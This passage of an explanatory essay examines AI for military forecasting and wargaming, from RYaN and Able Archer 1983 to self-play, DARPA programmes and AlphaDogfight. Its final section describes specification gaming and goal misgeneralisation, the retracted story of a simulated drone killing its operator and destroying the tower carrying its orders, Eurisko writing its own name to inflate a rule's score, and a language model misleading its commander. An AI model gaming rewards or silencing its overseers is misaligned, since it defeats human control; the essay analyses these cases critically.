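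This reliance on recent violence can produce too many warnings. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) maps the VIEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The forecast looked much like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares of the map, but only 7 squares had that many, so at least 12 of the warnings were false. A rival model, ShapeFinder, flagged 8 squares. This single map illustrates a weakness but doesn't measure overall performance.

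Iacus and colleagues ran a more recent and wider test, covering August 2024 to July 2025. They report that their program was substantially more accurate than the official VIEWS forecasts from one to twelve months ahead. People with a competing model made all of these comparisons, and they had an incentive to choose favourable ones. But the VIEWS forecasts and the death counts are public, so the VIEWS team can check the results and respond.

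A forecast that a war will continue next month near where it was last month is useful to an aid agency, but it is little help to someone who wants warning of a surprise attack. The river between Blue and Red has been peaceful, so a model that learns mainly from recent deaths has almost no data from there.

American intelligence officers developed Raven Sentry in Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020 to warn of insurgent attacks, using open data such as the weather and records of earlier attacks. Thomas Spahr, an army officer who had served on the intelligence staff there, wrote in the US Army journal *Parameters* in 2024 that it had reached about 70% accuracy by October 2020. That figure came from inside the project, and it is hard to interpret. If insurgents attack a given district in 5% of weeks, software that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. The figure might instead mean that Raven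 Sentry predicted 70% of attacks, or that 70% of its warnings came true, which would be far more impressive. American forces left in August 2021, before the system had built up a long record.

The Global Information Dominance Experiments, the American series behind General VanHerck's talk of seeing "days in advance", seem to have no public score. The third experiment ran from 8 to 15 July 2021, according to Breaking Defense. It involved 11 of the military's major commands and a scenario in which a rival such as China or Russia might threaten a supply route like the Panama Canal, Defense One reported. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* made a weaker claim than the general's, that the tools "could someday" give days of warning. The official account on the website of Air University, an air force college, quotes VanHerck on better logistics, planning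 and sharing of intelligence, none of which is a forecast. A staged threat can show whether software notices a pattern that the organisers know is there, but finding the false-alarm rate would require running the software through a few hundred ordinary weeks and counting its false alarms.

### RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a first strike

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union ran a system to warn of a nuclear missile attack, which had never happened before. It was called RYaN, after the Russian words for such an attack, though some documents write VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". The name covered both a computer model and a worldwide effort to collect signs of an attack. The fullest official American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015.

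According to the Board, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed the model in the 1970s and began using it in 1979. It had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, economic and political factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model set total US power at 100 and measured Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts considered the country safe at 60 but would have preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB was to tell the political leadership that it could no longer guarantee the country's security.

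A score of 45 measured relative strength, not probability. To forecast an attack from it, the KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. That assumption was open to doubt, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The builders could not test their threshold of 40 on later events, because there had been no surprise nuclear attacks.

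The Board suspected that the leadership found the model persuasive, since nearly all the leaders had trained as engineers. The KGB reportedly sent them the model's results every month. One partly censored passage mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the leaders had based any war plan on the model, and did not know how much the score influenced them.

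The collection effort began in 1981. In May, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He gave a special institute until November to work out what the KGB's foreign stations should look for, and some officers thought the rush produced poor instructions. In February 1983, Moscow sent London and other stations in NATO countries a standing order to watch for war preparations. Moscow believed a strike would follow 7 to 10 days after NATO's preliminary decision.

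*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, draws on the files of the Stasi, the East German security service, to describe what officers had to watch. Their tasks included checking the stocks of blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. A KGB catalogue of November 1984, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, was much more detailed. Schaefer and colleagues report that it listed 292 indicators, some of which concerned the White House car park. The Stasi estimated that it could cover 226 of the 292. The Board adds that officers in the United States also had to follow the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

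Some of this monitoring was sensible. Jones, one of the three commentators on the Stasi files, points out that the watchers had found the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. But a long list of indicators also produces false alarms. If each of 292 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in a peaceful week, someone looking for signs of war would find an average of about 15 a week.

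Stations had to report every two weeks even when they had nothing new. This was good practice in principle, because a false-alarm rate can only be calculated from a record that includes quiet periods, but it does not seem to have worked that way in London. The Board reports that none of the political officers working on the task there believed an attack was close, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station still sent alarming reports on Western military preparations to satisfy the demand. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a vicious circle. Moscow asked for alarming information, became more alarmed when it arrived, and asked for more. The KGB's fear could therefore grow even if NATO's behaviour stayed the same. A hundred such reports are also much weaker evidence than they look, because they were all written in response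 to the same request from headquarters.

### What happened in November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise, Able Archer. The 1983 exercise used new procedures and simulated raising NATO's forces from normal readiness to general alert. According to the Board, the Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence flights, far more than during earlier Able Archers. They also stopped nearly all other military flying for a week and moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers running the exercise saw signs of unusual activity but took no action.

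Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was, and American intelligence assessments also differed. A CIA analysis of December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. Two formal estimates in 1984 held that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the Board rejected that certainty. It believed that the fear was real and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", though it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for twelve years to have the Board's review released, took it as evidence that the war scare was real.

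Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from archives across the former Soviet bloc that Able Archer was not a near-disaster. He finds that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the bloc's observers followed the exercise fairly calmly. He also quotes Andropov telling the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

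The dates of the surviving documents favour Miles's account of RYaN itself. The KGB set up a division to coordinate RYaN work only in July 1984. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that the KGB was still explaining a new early-detection system to its East German partners the following month. Schaefer and colleagues found that the Stasi's own collection didn't begin in earnest until early 1985. So there is very little evidence that the computer nearly started a war in November 1983. The air forces' alert is a separate matter, because Soviet generals had reason to be wary of a large NATO exercise even without RYaN. Soviet doctrine had long assumed that an attack might begin under cover of one. It is harder to say whether the generals were frightened or merely careful, and no RYaN report from that November has come to light.

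The account of the vicious circle relies heavily on Gordievsky, though it doesn't require there to have been a near-disaster. For example, only the first page of the February 1983 order has appeared in facsimile, and he supplied the rest in translation. The Stasi files support much of what he described. They also show that people inside the system had noticed the risk. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence voiced concern about being misled by faulty indicators, and Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, wanted constant checks on whether a supposed crisis was real.

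### When acting on a forecast changes the result

In the circle Gordievsky described, the demand for reports distorted their content. Red's reaction to Blue's tanks can change the commander's ranking, and it can also make the record unreliable for judging a forecast.

Suppose 100 crises occur at the river, and in each the system correctly gives a 30% chance that Red will attack if Blue does nothing. Blue reinforces the bridge every time. If that deters Red and cuts the chance to 6%, there will be about 6 attacks and 94 apparent false alarms. Blue will have prevented about 24 attacks, but the record doesn't show which of the 94 quiet crises would otherwise have ended in one. A reviewer who looks only at forecasts and attacks will conclude that the system exaggerates the danger fivefold. Engineers who retrain the system on this record will teach it to ignore valid warning signs, and Blue may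 then fail to reinforce the bridge in the next crisis.

If Blue's reinforcement frightens Red into striking first, and the chance of attack rises from 30% to 60%, about 60 attacks follow in 100 cases. Blue's response caused half of them, but all are recorded as successes for the warning. The system's forecasts now look too low, and retraining makes it raise the alarm sooner. Blue then mobilises sooner, which frightens Red more.

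VanHerck told Breaking Defense that he wanted earlier warning partly to avoid wars. If a system succeeds in this, many of the attacks it predicted will never have happened. Håvard Hegre, speaking for the VIEWS project, makes the same point about peacemaking in PRIO's announcement of the project's forecasts for 2026. He describes the forecasts as best estimates that diplomacy, aid or outside intervention can change.

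One remedy is to record one's own side's actions alongside the opponent's. In 1983 American commanders had wide freedom in running exercises, and the Board found that many officials couldn't match their own secret activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. Some American agencies had even given Soviet intelligence, through double agents, material that could be read as implying plans for a first strike. A fuller record would let forecasters give two estimates of the chance of attack, one if Blue reinforces and one if it doesn't.

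Only one of the two numbers can be checked in a given crisis, because Blue either reinforces or holds back. Comparing crises in which it reinforced with those in which it held back helps a little, but commanders reinforce when they are most worried, so the crises with reinforcement were more dangerous from the start. An army could avoid this bias by choosing at random which roads to patrol, but it can't decide at random whether to answer a nuclear alert.

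The Board proposed an alternative called comparative risk assessment. Analysts would set out each plausible explanation of the evidence, give it a rough probability, and judge how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that in 1983 analysts had put the chance that Soviet fear was genuine at only 20%, and that toning down the exercise would have caused 1 unit of harm, while carrying on would have caused 100 if the fear was genuine. The expected harm from carrying on would have been 20 units, compared with 1 for toning it down, so toning it down would have been the better choice even though analysts thought the fear was probably a bluff.

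This method is better than asking only which explanation is most likely, but its probabilities are guesses about events that happen once, so nobody can check whether they are calibrated. A Soviet planner could also have used it to justify almost anything, including striking first, by multiplying a small chance of an American first strike by the destruction of the Soviet Union. To avoid that conclusion, the planner would have to count the harm done if the warning was false and the chance that preparing to strike would provoke the American attack.

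A more common safeguard is independent confirmation. In the earlier example, one alarm means a 1.8% chance of attack. If an unrelated system with the same error rates raises an alarm in the same week, the chance rises to about 24%, and an alarm from a third raises it to about 85%. These figures hold only if the systems are unrelated. Two programs that count the same fuel trucks in the same photographs will make the same mistakes, and an opponent can fool both with the same decoys.

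Confirmation also takes time, and the Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO began deploying in Europe in late 1983 would leave Moscow about 8 minutes of warning.

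## How software learns to fight by playing

A warning system estimates Red's next move from records of what armies have done. An agent that plays Red in a simulation doesn't need these records, because it learns by attacking thousands of times and repeating whatever worked. In 2020 an agent trained this way beat an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator. The US defence department now wants similar software to plan battles between thousands of ships, aircraft and vehicles.

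### From one result to a better policy

Reinforcement learning treats a battle as a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives the state, s, which might list the position and fuel of every tank. It chooses an action, a, and the simulation engine returns a new state and a reward, r. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Even a small battle has too many states to list, so a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, usually computes these probabilities.

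Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is 1 for holding the bridge at the end, J is the share of runs in which Blue holds it.

Suppose that Blue's agent makes a single choice, between reinforcing the bridge and holding its reserves back, and begins by picking each half the time. It reinforces, keeps the bridge and receives a reward of 1. One common family of algorithms, policy gradient methods, then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, like this:

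θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π(a|s)

G is the return the agent got, b is the return it usually gets, and α sets the size of the change. The last term gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. With α at 0.4, b at 0.5 and one adjustable number for each action, the win raises the chance of reinforcing from 50% to about 55%. A loss would have cut it to about 45%. Since the agent may have won by luck, it has to learn in small steps over many battles.

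A real battle can have thousands of actions and only one result. The update then makes every action in a winning run more likely, including mistakes, so learning which actions are useful takes far longer. Designers often add small rewards along the way to speed this up, as Corbett did by rewarding the squad for approaching its enemy, but an agent may learn to collect those rewards instead of winning.

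Red complicates the objective, because it chooses its actions too. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, and Blue looks for the policy that does best against the Red most able to hurt it:

max_π min_μ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Blue's policy is π, Red's is μ, and the rewards are those Blue receives. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the maximin equals the minimax, provided both sides may choose at random. Blue therefore loses nothing by committing to its policy before Red does. The pair of policies that achieves this value is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone.

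Most wars aren't zero-sum, since both sides can end up worse off. An agent trained on a zero-sum reward can't find a ceasefire that benefits both sides, because that reward counts any gain for one side as an equal loss for the other.

### A game with two sites

Suppose that Blue has two sites but can guard only one, and Red picks one to attack without knowing which. A hit on site A costs Blue 2 if nobody is guarding it, and a hit on site B costs 1. A hit on a guarded site costs nothing. Blue's losses are:

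| | Red attacks A | Red attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Blue guards B | 2 | 0 |

If Blue guards A with probability p, it loses 2(1 − p) on average when Red attacks A and p when Red attacks B. Red will choose the target that gives the larger loss, so Blue does best by making the two equal. Solving 2(1 − p) = p gives p = 2/3, so Blue should guard A two thirds of the time, and it then loses 2/3 on average whatever Red does. A is worth more to Red but is usually guarded, and the same calculation for Red has it attacking A only one third of the time.

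Suppose Blue's engineers train a defender only against attacks on A. It learns to guard A every time and finishes training with a perfect record. Then a new attacker always attacks B, and Blue loses 1 in every round. Exploitability measures this weakness as the strategy's loss to the opponent best suited to beat it, minus the loss at equilibrium. Here it is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

A defender that flips a coin does much worse in the same training, losing an average of 1 against attacks on A. But no opponent can do better against it than by attacking A, so its exploitability is also 1/3. The two defenders are equally exploitable even though their training scores were 0 and 1. A strategy's score against a fixed opponent can therefore be a very poor guide to how it will do against one that adapts.

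If Red attacks A every time, perhaps because its commander is stubborn, Blue would lose nothing if it always guarded A, whereas the equilibrium strategy still loses 2/3 a round. Blue accepts that loss because the equilibrium protects it against a cleverer Red.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game the size of a battle, but engineers can freeze the policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The policy is at least as exploitable as the amount that opponent gains beyond the equilibrium value, which engineers usually have to estimate too. If the opponent gains nothing beyond that value, the policy may be sound, or the opponent may not have trained for long enough.

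### Self-play, populations and search

Self-play is an easy way to get an opponent that adapts, but the two sides can end up repeating the same strategies. If Blue guards A, Red learns to attack B. Blue then moves its guard to B, Red goes back to A, and Blue follows. Each side keeps beating the latest version of the other, so scores improve during training even though neither side gets closer to the equilibrium.

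One remedy is to make each side respond to all of its opponent's past versions, not just the latest. In the two-site game, the average of their choices then settles at the equilibrium. Developers can also train against a population of opponents with different styles. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included agents whose task was to find weaknesses in the main agents.

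The opponents in a population need to keep learning. Suppose that Blue trains against a fixed group of attackers who choose A one third of the time, as the equilibrium requires. Blue then loses 2/3 on average whether it always guards A, always guards B or uses any mixture of the two, so its rewards don't favour guarding A two thirds of the time. Blue learns to do that only if Red responds to it, attacking B more when Blue guards A too often and A more when Blue guards B too often.

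Tree search looks ahead from the current position. The program tries a move, simulates the opponent's replies, plays on and records the result. Monte Carlo tree search does this many times and spends more of its tries on branches that have gone well. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a review for the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, points out that such methods need no training if the simulation engine is fast and a program can copy the engine's state. Developers can also combine them with learning by having a trained network suggest which moves to examine.

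Search is harder when the players hide things from each other, as they do in most military problems. If a program assumes Red can see Blue's guard, it will calculate that Blue loses 1, because Red attacks the other site. It will calculate a loss of 0 if it assumes Blue can see the attack coming. The correct expected loss is 2/3, and finding it requires a method that keeps track of what each side knows.

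Wargames also involve very large numbers of possible actions and decisions. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a player of Command: Modern Air/Naval Operations, a commercial wargame, has more than 10¹⁰ possible actions at a time and makes about 100,000 decisions in a game. They estimate that a single training run of AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess, cost $250,000 or more, and that the StarCraft II work cost several million dollars. For wargames, they suggest giving the agent ready-made scripts, such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar", and letting it learn when to use each. This can make learning orders of magnitude faster, but the agent can no longer invent a manoeuvre that its scripts don't allow.

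### Machines that propose plans

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-shot research, applies these ideas to whole military plans in a programme called SCEPTER. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, software agents with goals but no script explore a simplified model of the battle and look for courses of action that would surprise a human planner. The best few are then tested in a detailed simulator that the military already trusts, and people review them.

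DARPA says the simplified search, which gains speed by leaving out detail, runs at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time with up to 10,000 agents. That matches or beats the speed the Air Force wants for its wargames, but DARPA publishes no test results with the figure.

Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* describes how three contractors tried different ways of deciding what to leave out. Charles River Analytics combined human rules of thumb with machine learning. Parallax Advanced Research had experts draw a flowchart of events and what might follow each, and one retired air force sergeant's chart contained almost a thousand events. BAE Systems used data from existing military simulators to build a simpler imitation of them. Marco Pravia, a BAE scientist, acknowledged that human experts have to judge whether the imitation has dropped only trivial details.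 Aaron Kofford, who managed the programme, said at the time that it was still at the "can this possibly work?" stage.

Checking high-scoring plans in a trusted simulator can catch those that scored well only because the simplified model was wrong, but it misses good plans that the simplified model scored badly, because those are never checked.

In 2025 DARPA asked small firms for simplified models that could judge plans quickly. One firm asked whether it could use reinforcement learning to generate Red's courses of action. DARPA (2025) answered that any method would do if it ran many times faster than real time and the firm could validate it against a trusted physics simulator. But DARPA also wanted the models to cover diplomacy, finance and law enforcement, and a physics simulator can't validate those parts.

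The clearest official request for self-play came in May 2026, in a Pentagon research topic for small businesses. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026), a commercial copy of the notice, gives the closing date as 24 June and says bidders needed a working prototype with measured results against expert human teams. Govly's *SBIR Solicitation* (2023), another commercial listing, whose dates are evidently wrong, gives the topic number as OSW26BZ02-DV004 and the sponsor as the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. According to the text reproduced by G2Xchange, the Pentagon wants an engine that computes approximate equilibria and learns Blue's and Red's strategies together, "without requiring a priori assumptions about adversary tactics". The most important test is whether the engine can defeat experienced red teams. Commanders must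 also be able to understand its plans, and it should run on ordinary workstations.

The idea isn't new to the American military. HigherGov's *Computational Game Theory AI Solution with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need* records a December 2020 contract worth up to $2.7 million. According to the contract's abstract, planners do a poor job of exploring the possible strategies of Blue and Red.

Dropping assumptions about Red's tactics is useful, since an enemy may do something that isn't in its manuals. But the engine still needs assumptions about Red's weapons and goals. In the two-site game, self-play finds the right answer only if the values entered, 2 for site A and 1 for site B, are correct. If a hit on B is really worth 3, Blue should guard A 40% of the time, and self-play with the wrong values won't show this.

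DARPA's *DISCORD*, a programme that invited proposals in the same month, is the agency's contribution to Ender's Foundry, the Pentagon's simulation project. It is meant to take in live sensor data and offer commanders a set of very different tactics that an adversary can't predict. Variety helps in the two-site game because any Blue that always does the same thing is easy to beat. But a commander with six good plans who always picks the most cautious one is still predictable. To gain the full benefit, the commander would have to choose partly at random, and few are likely to want to explain such a choice afterwards.

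### AlphaDogfight and the flights that followed

DARPA had already tested learning agents in a much smaller fight in its AlphaDogfight Trials, where two simulated F-16 fighters fought within sight of each other. In the first round, eight teams flew their programs against five opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had built (Host, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). The first two trials took place in October 2019 and January 2020 (DARPA, 2020). The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020, online because of the pandemic. Falco, a program from the small contractor Heron Systems, beat the other programs and then defeated an air force pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0.

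Banger had graduated from the air force's weapons instructor course, which C4ISRNET describes as highly selective. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by the developers of the program that came second in the tournament, reports that their program also beat a graduate of the F-16 course 5–0. It had several policies, each for a different part of a dogfight, and a higher-level policy that switched between them as the fight developed. Two separate designs had won every round against highly trained pilots, so luck is a poor explanation.

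Falco's advantages in the simulator explain more of its win. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) noted that the programs had perfect information about the state of the fight, while the organisers could give Banger only a partial equivalent. A real aircraft has to find its opponent with sensors that can be wrong. Fortune (2020) reported that Falco also aimed its guns more accurately than Banger at high speed. That advantage might survive in a real aircraft if the sensors were good enough. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

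The next step was a real fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. In December 2022 AI agents flew it on 12 tests over California. AFRL, the laboratory that maintains AFSIM, reports that the agents' opponents were simulated. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air.

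The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacking ones, and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose. An officer at the test pilot school said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, 2,000 feet takes a little over a second to cover.

Software of Falco's generation could not have been moved into the aircraft unchanged. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent in the 2020 simulator had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That total doesn't separate changes to the learned policies from changes to the systems around them, but it suggests that software able to win in a simulator still needed a lot of work before it could fly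 safely.

Neither DARPA nor AFRL told The Washington Times who won the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that AI agents can manoeuvre a real fighter close to another one without an accident, but they aren't public evidence that the agents fight better than people. DARPA says the demonstrations continued in 2024.

### The Mindgame tournament

On 14 October 2026 Marine Corps University announced the Mindgame tournament, a larger comparison between people and software in which military personnel will play online against an AI opponent. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* lists two scenarios, one between two aircraft carrier groups and one with a drone swarm. The tournament uses Command Professional Edition, from the family of games that Goodman and colleagues examined. Play runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

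The company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent for the Mindgame tournament. According to a Marine Corps message cited in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026), the opponent uses computational game theory and adjusts its strategy during the game instead of following a script. Players can discuss their finished games with a language model that helps them find their mistakes.

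The scoring rules will make the results hard to interpret. Players can face the AI as often as software licences allow. They must finish at least five games in each scenario, and only their five best scores in each count. Somebody who loses 20 games in each scenario and wins five can finish level with somebody who wins every time. This is a sensible way to encourage practice, but the university would have to publish every game, not just the final table, to show how often people beat the software.

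The same rules could make Mindgame a useful test of exploitability. If Strategy Robot leaves its program unchanged for the four months, hundreds of games will show whether people can find a weakness and keep using it. A player who finds one can exploit it five times and go to the top of the table.

### Why training a defender produces an attacker

Blue learned to divide its guard between the two sites only because Red exploited every other choice. Against a weak Red, it would have kept guarding only A. DARPA makes this practical case for capable artificial opponents in its description of COMBAT, a project for army exercises. It says the people who play Red in these exercises rely on long-established tactics, so the project aims to build a Red brigade that develops new tactics in response to what Blue does.

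An effective Red also shows how to attack Blue. After self-play on the two-site game, the engineers have a defender that guards A two thirds of the time and an attacker that hits B two thirds of the time, even if they wanted only the defender. If one network plays both sides, with an input that sets which side it plays, changing that input turns the defender into the attacker. If there are two networks, the engineers can delete Red's, but anyone who has the engine and the training program can train another.

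In some fights, there is hardly any distinction between attack and defence. A dogfighting agent turns to escape its opponent and to get behind it, often in the same manoeuvre. The two carrier groups in Mindgame each have to find and sink the other.

Officers learn in much the same way. In the qualifying rounds for another Marine Corps tournament, Marine Corps University has each competitor play two games at once against the same opponent, for example as Blue in one and Red in the other. Nobody thinks playing both sides makes them disloyal, and an army needs to be able to attack.

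A program may go further than most players to gain an advantage. Breaking Defense (2020) described Gamebreaker, a DARPA project to build AI that finds ways to unbalance commercial strategy games. Game designers try to give both sides a fair chance, but a general would want any unfair advantage available. The same methods may also find and exploit errors in the simulator.

Some of this software is meant for use outside simulations. In July 2026 US Special Operations Command invited small firms to develop software that computes plans for both Blue and Red and coordinates a swarm of at least 200 drones. Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026) lists the requirements, which include preparing for a demonstration more than 100 nautical miles offshore. Participating firms must also turn the commander's intent into a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome.

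How far an attacking skill can spread depends partly on what the program can do. A policy for the two-site game can only choose A or B, and a dogfighting policy can only fly an aircraft and fire its guns. Neither could mislead its own commander in a written report, but a language model trained as Red could.

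## Strategies that win in the simulator for the wrong reasons

A dogfighting program can learn a strategy its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it, because training reinforces whatever scores well, even for bad reasons. The reward may omit something that matters, and the agent may exploit the omission, which researchers call specification gaming. The simulator may be wrong about the world, a problem engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. Or the agent may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Engineers have to work out which failure they have, because a better reward won't correct wrong missile data in the simulator.

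### Plan A, Plan B and the radar

Suppose Blue trains an agent to plan a counter-attack across the river. The reward is the number of Red units destroyed minus the number of Blue units lost. Plan A destroys 10 and loses 2, so it scores 8. Plan B destroys 12 and loses 3, so it scores 9, and the agent chooses it. But Plan B also destroys a radar that warns Red of incoming nuclear missiles. Red's leaders can no longer see whether a nuclear strike is coming, and they may conclude that Blue destroyed the radar to prepare for one.

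If the engine represents this correctly, the fault is in the reward, which gives the radar no value. Anyone who knows what the radar does can spot the problem by watching a replay, without a real battle.

A simulator error is harder to see. Suppose Red guards the radar with a missile battery that Blue's analysts left out of the engine. Blue would lose 6 units in a real attack instead of 3, so Plan B would be worth only 6. The replay doesn't reveal the error, because the battery is missing there too. To find it, engineers have to compare the engine with something outside it, such as new photographs of the site or a second simulator that another team built from different data.

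Now suppose the engineers add the battery and make the reward penalise destroying the radar, but the radar stands at the northern edge of the map in every training battle. The agent learns to keep away from the north and finishes training with a perfect record. In a real crisis the radar is south of the bridge, and the agent skilfully destroys it. The engineers could have found this fault by moving only the radar in the simulator. The agent's tactics would have stayed skilful while its score fell, whereas in specification gaming the score stays high.

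The failures can overlap. If every run ends when Blue takes the bridge, the engine never simulates a nuclear response an hour later, so a penalty for that response would never apply. The engineers would have to extend the simulation before they could correct the reward.

### Who could put a number on escalation

With a penalty of 2 for destroying the radar, Plan B falls to 7 and the agent chooses Plan A. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. But the agent will still choose a plan that destroys the radar if the rest of the plan scores high enough. For example, a Plan C that destroys 15 Red units, loses 3 and also destroys the radar would score 12 before the penalty and 10 after it, which still beats Plan A.

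Doubt about the target reduces the expected penalty further. If the data suggest only a 10% chance that a building is an early-warning radar, the expected penalty is 0.2 and Plan B is worth 8.8. The agent would spare the building only if that chance were above 50%.

In principle, the penalty for destroying the radar should be the resulting increase in the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the harm such a war would do, measured in the reward's units. If a nuclear war is as bad as losing a million units, a penalty of 2 is right only if destroying the radar raises the chance of war by two in a million. If the true increase is one in a thousand, the penalty should be 1,000.

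There are too few cases for data to settle which figure is right, and historians still disagree about how dangerous even November 1983 was. Intelligence officers could say whether Red has other radars or satellites that cover the same approach. Specialists in Red's nuclear forces could give a range of estimates. Wargames with human players might reveal reactions nobody had considered, though not how probable they are. The political leaders who would answer for the war should decide how much risk to accept, but in practice someone much more junior could choose the number. The firms bidding for the US Special Operations drone swarm, for example, have to turn a commander's intent into a utility function themselves.

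Engineers can make the leaders' decision easier by reporting the penalty at which the ranking changes. For Plans A and B that penalty is 1, which on the scale above means an added risk of one in a million. A minister can't say exactly how much the attack would add to the risk of nuclear war, but can probably say that it would add more than one in a million.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

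The best-known example of a penalty going wrong is a story about a simulation that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator because the operator was stopping it from completing its mission. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* reports that, in his account, the drone then began to lose points for killing the operator, so it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

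Hamilton later told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. The original version of the story is still easy to find, partly because of headlines like The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, although the article itself includes the correction.

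The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and in principle it is, but only if the builders let the drone destroy the operator and the tower, keep the simulation running afterwards, and treat silence from the operator as permission to fire. A drone that needed an explicit order before each attack would gain nothing by silencing the operator.

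### Eurisko and the game of hide-and-seek

Some programs have found ways to win that nobody expected. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program Eurisko won the 1981 American championship of Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet. Eurisko's inventor, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, gave it descriptions of 146 concepts, such as acceleration and various weapons. It then designed fleets, tested them in about 10,000 simulated battles, and kept the rules of thumb that worked.

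Most human players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing by collins355 on a games forum, gives the same total, including 75 armoured missile ships. In the first battle Eurisko lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost all but one. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko got this idea from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round.

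None of this broke the rules, and it was good play in a tournament. But an admiral would be wrong to take it as advice, since the lifeboat's safety presumably came from how Traveller calculates hits. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko won again because some of its rules of thumb were general enough to still apply. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. He credited 60% of the first win to himself and 40% to the program, because he had checked its results and removed errors.

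A clearer case of specification gaming occurred in Eurisko. The program scored the worth of each of its rules of thumb, and Lenat noticed that one rule's score kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name in the field that recorded their creator.

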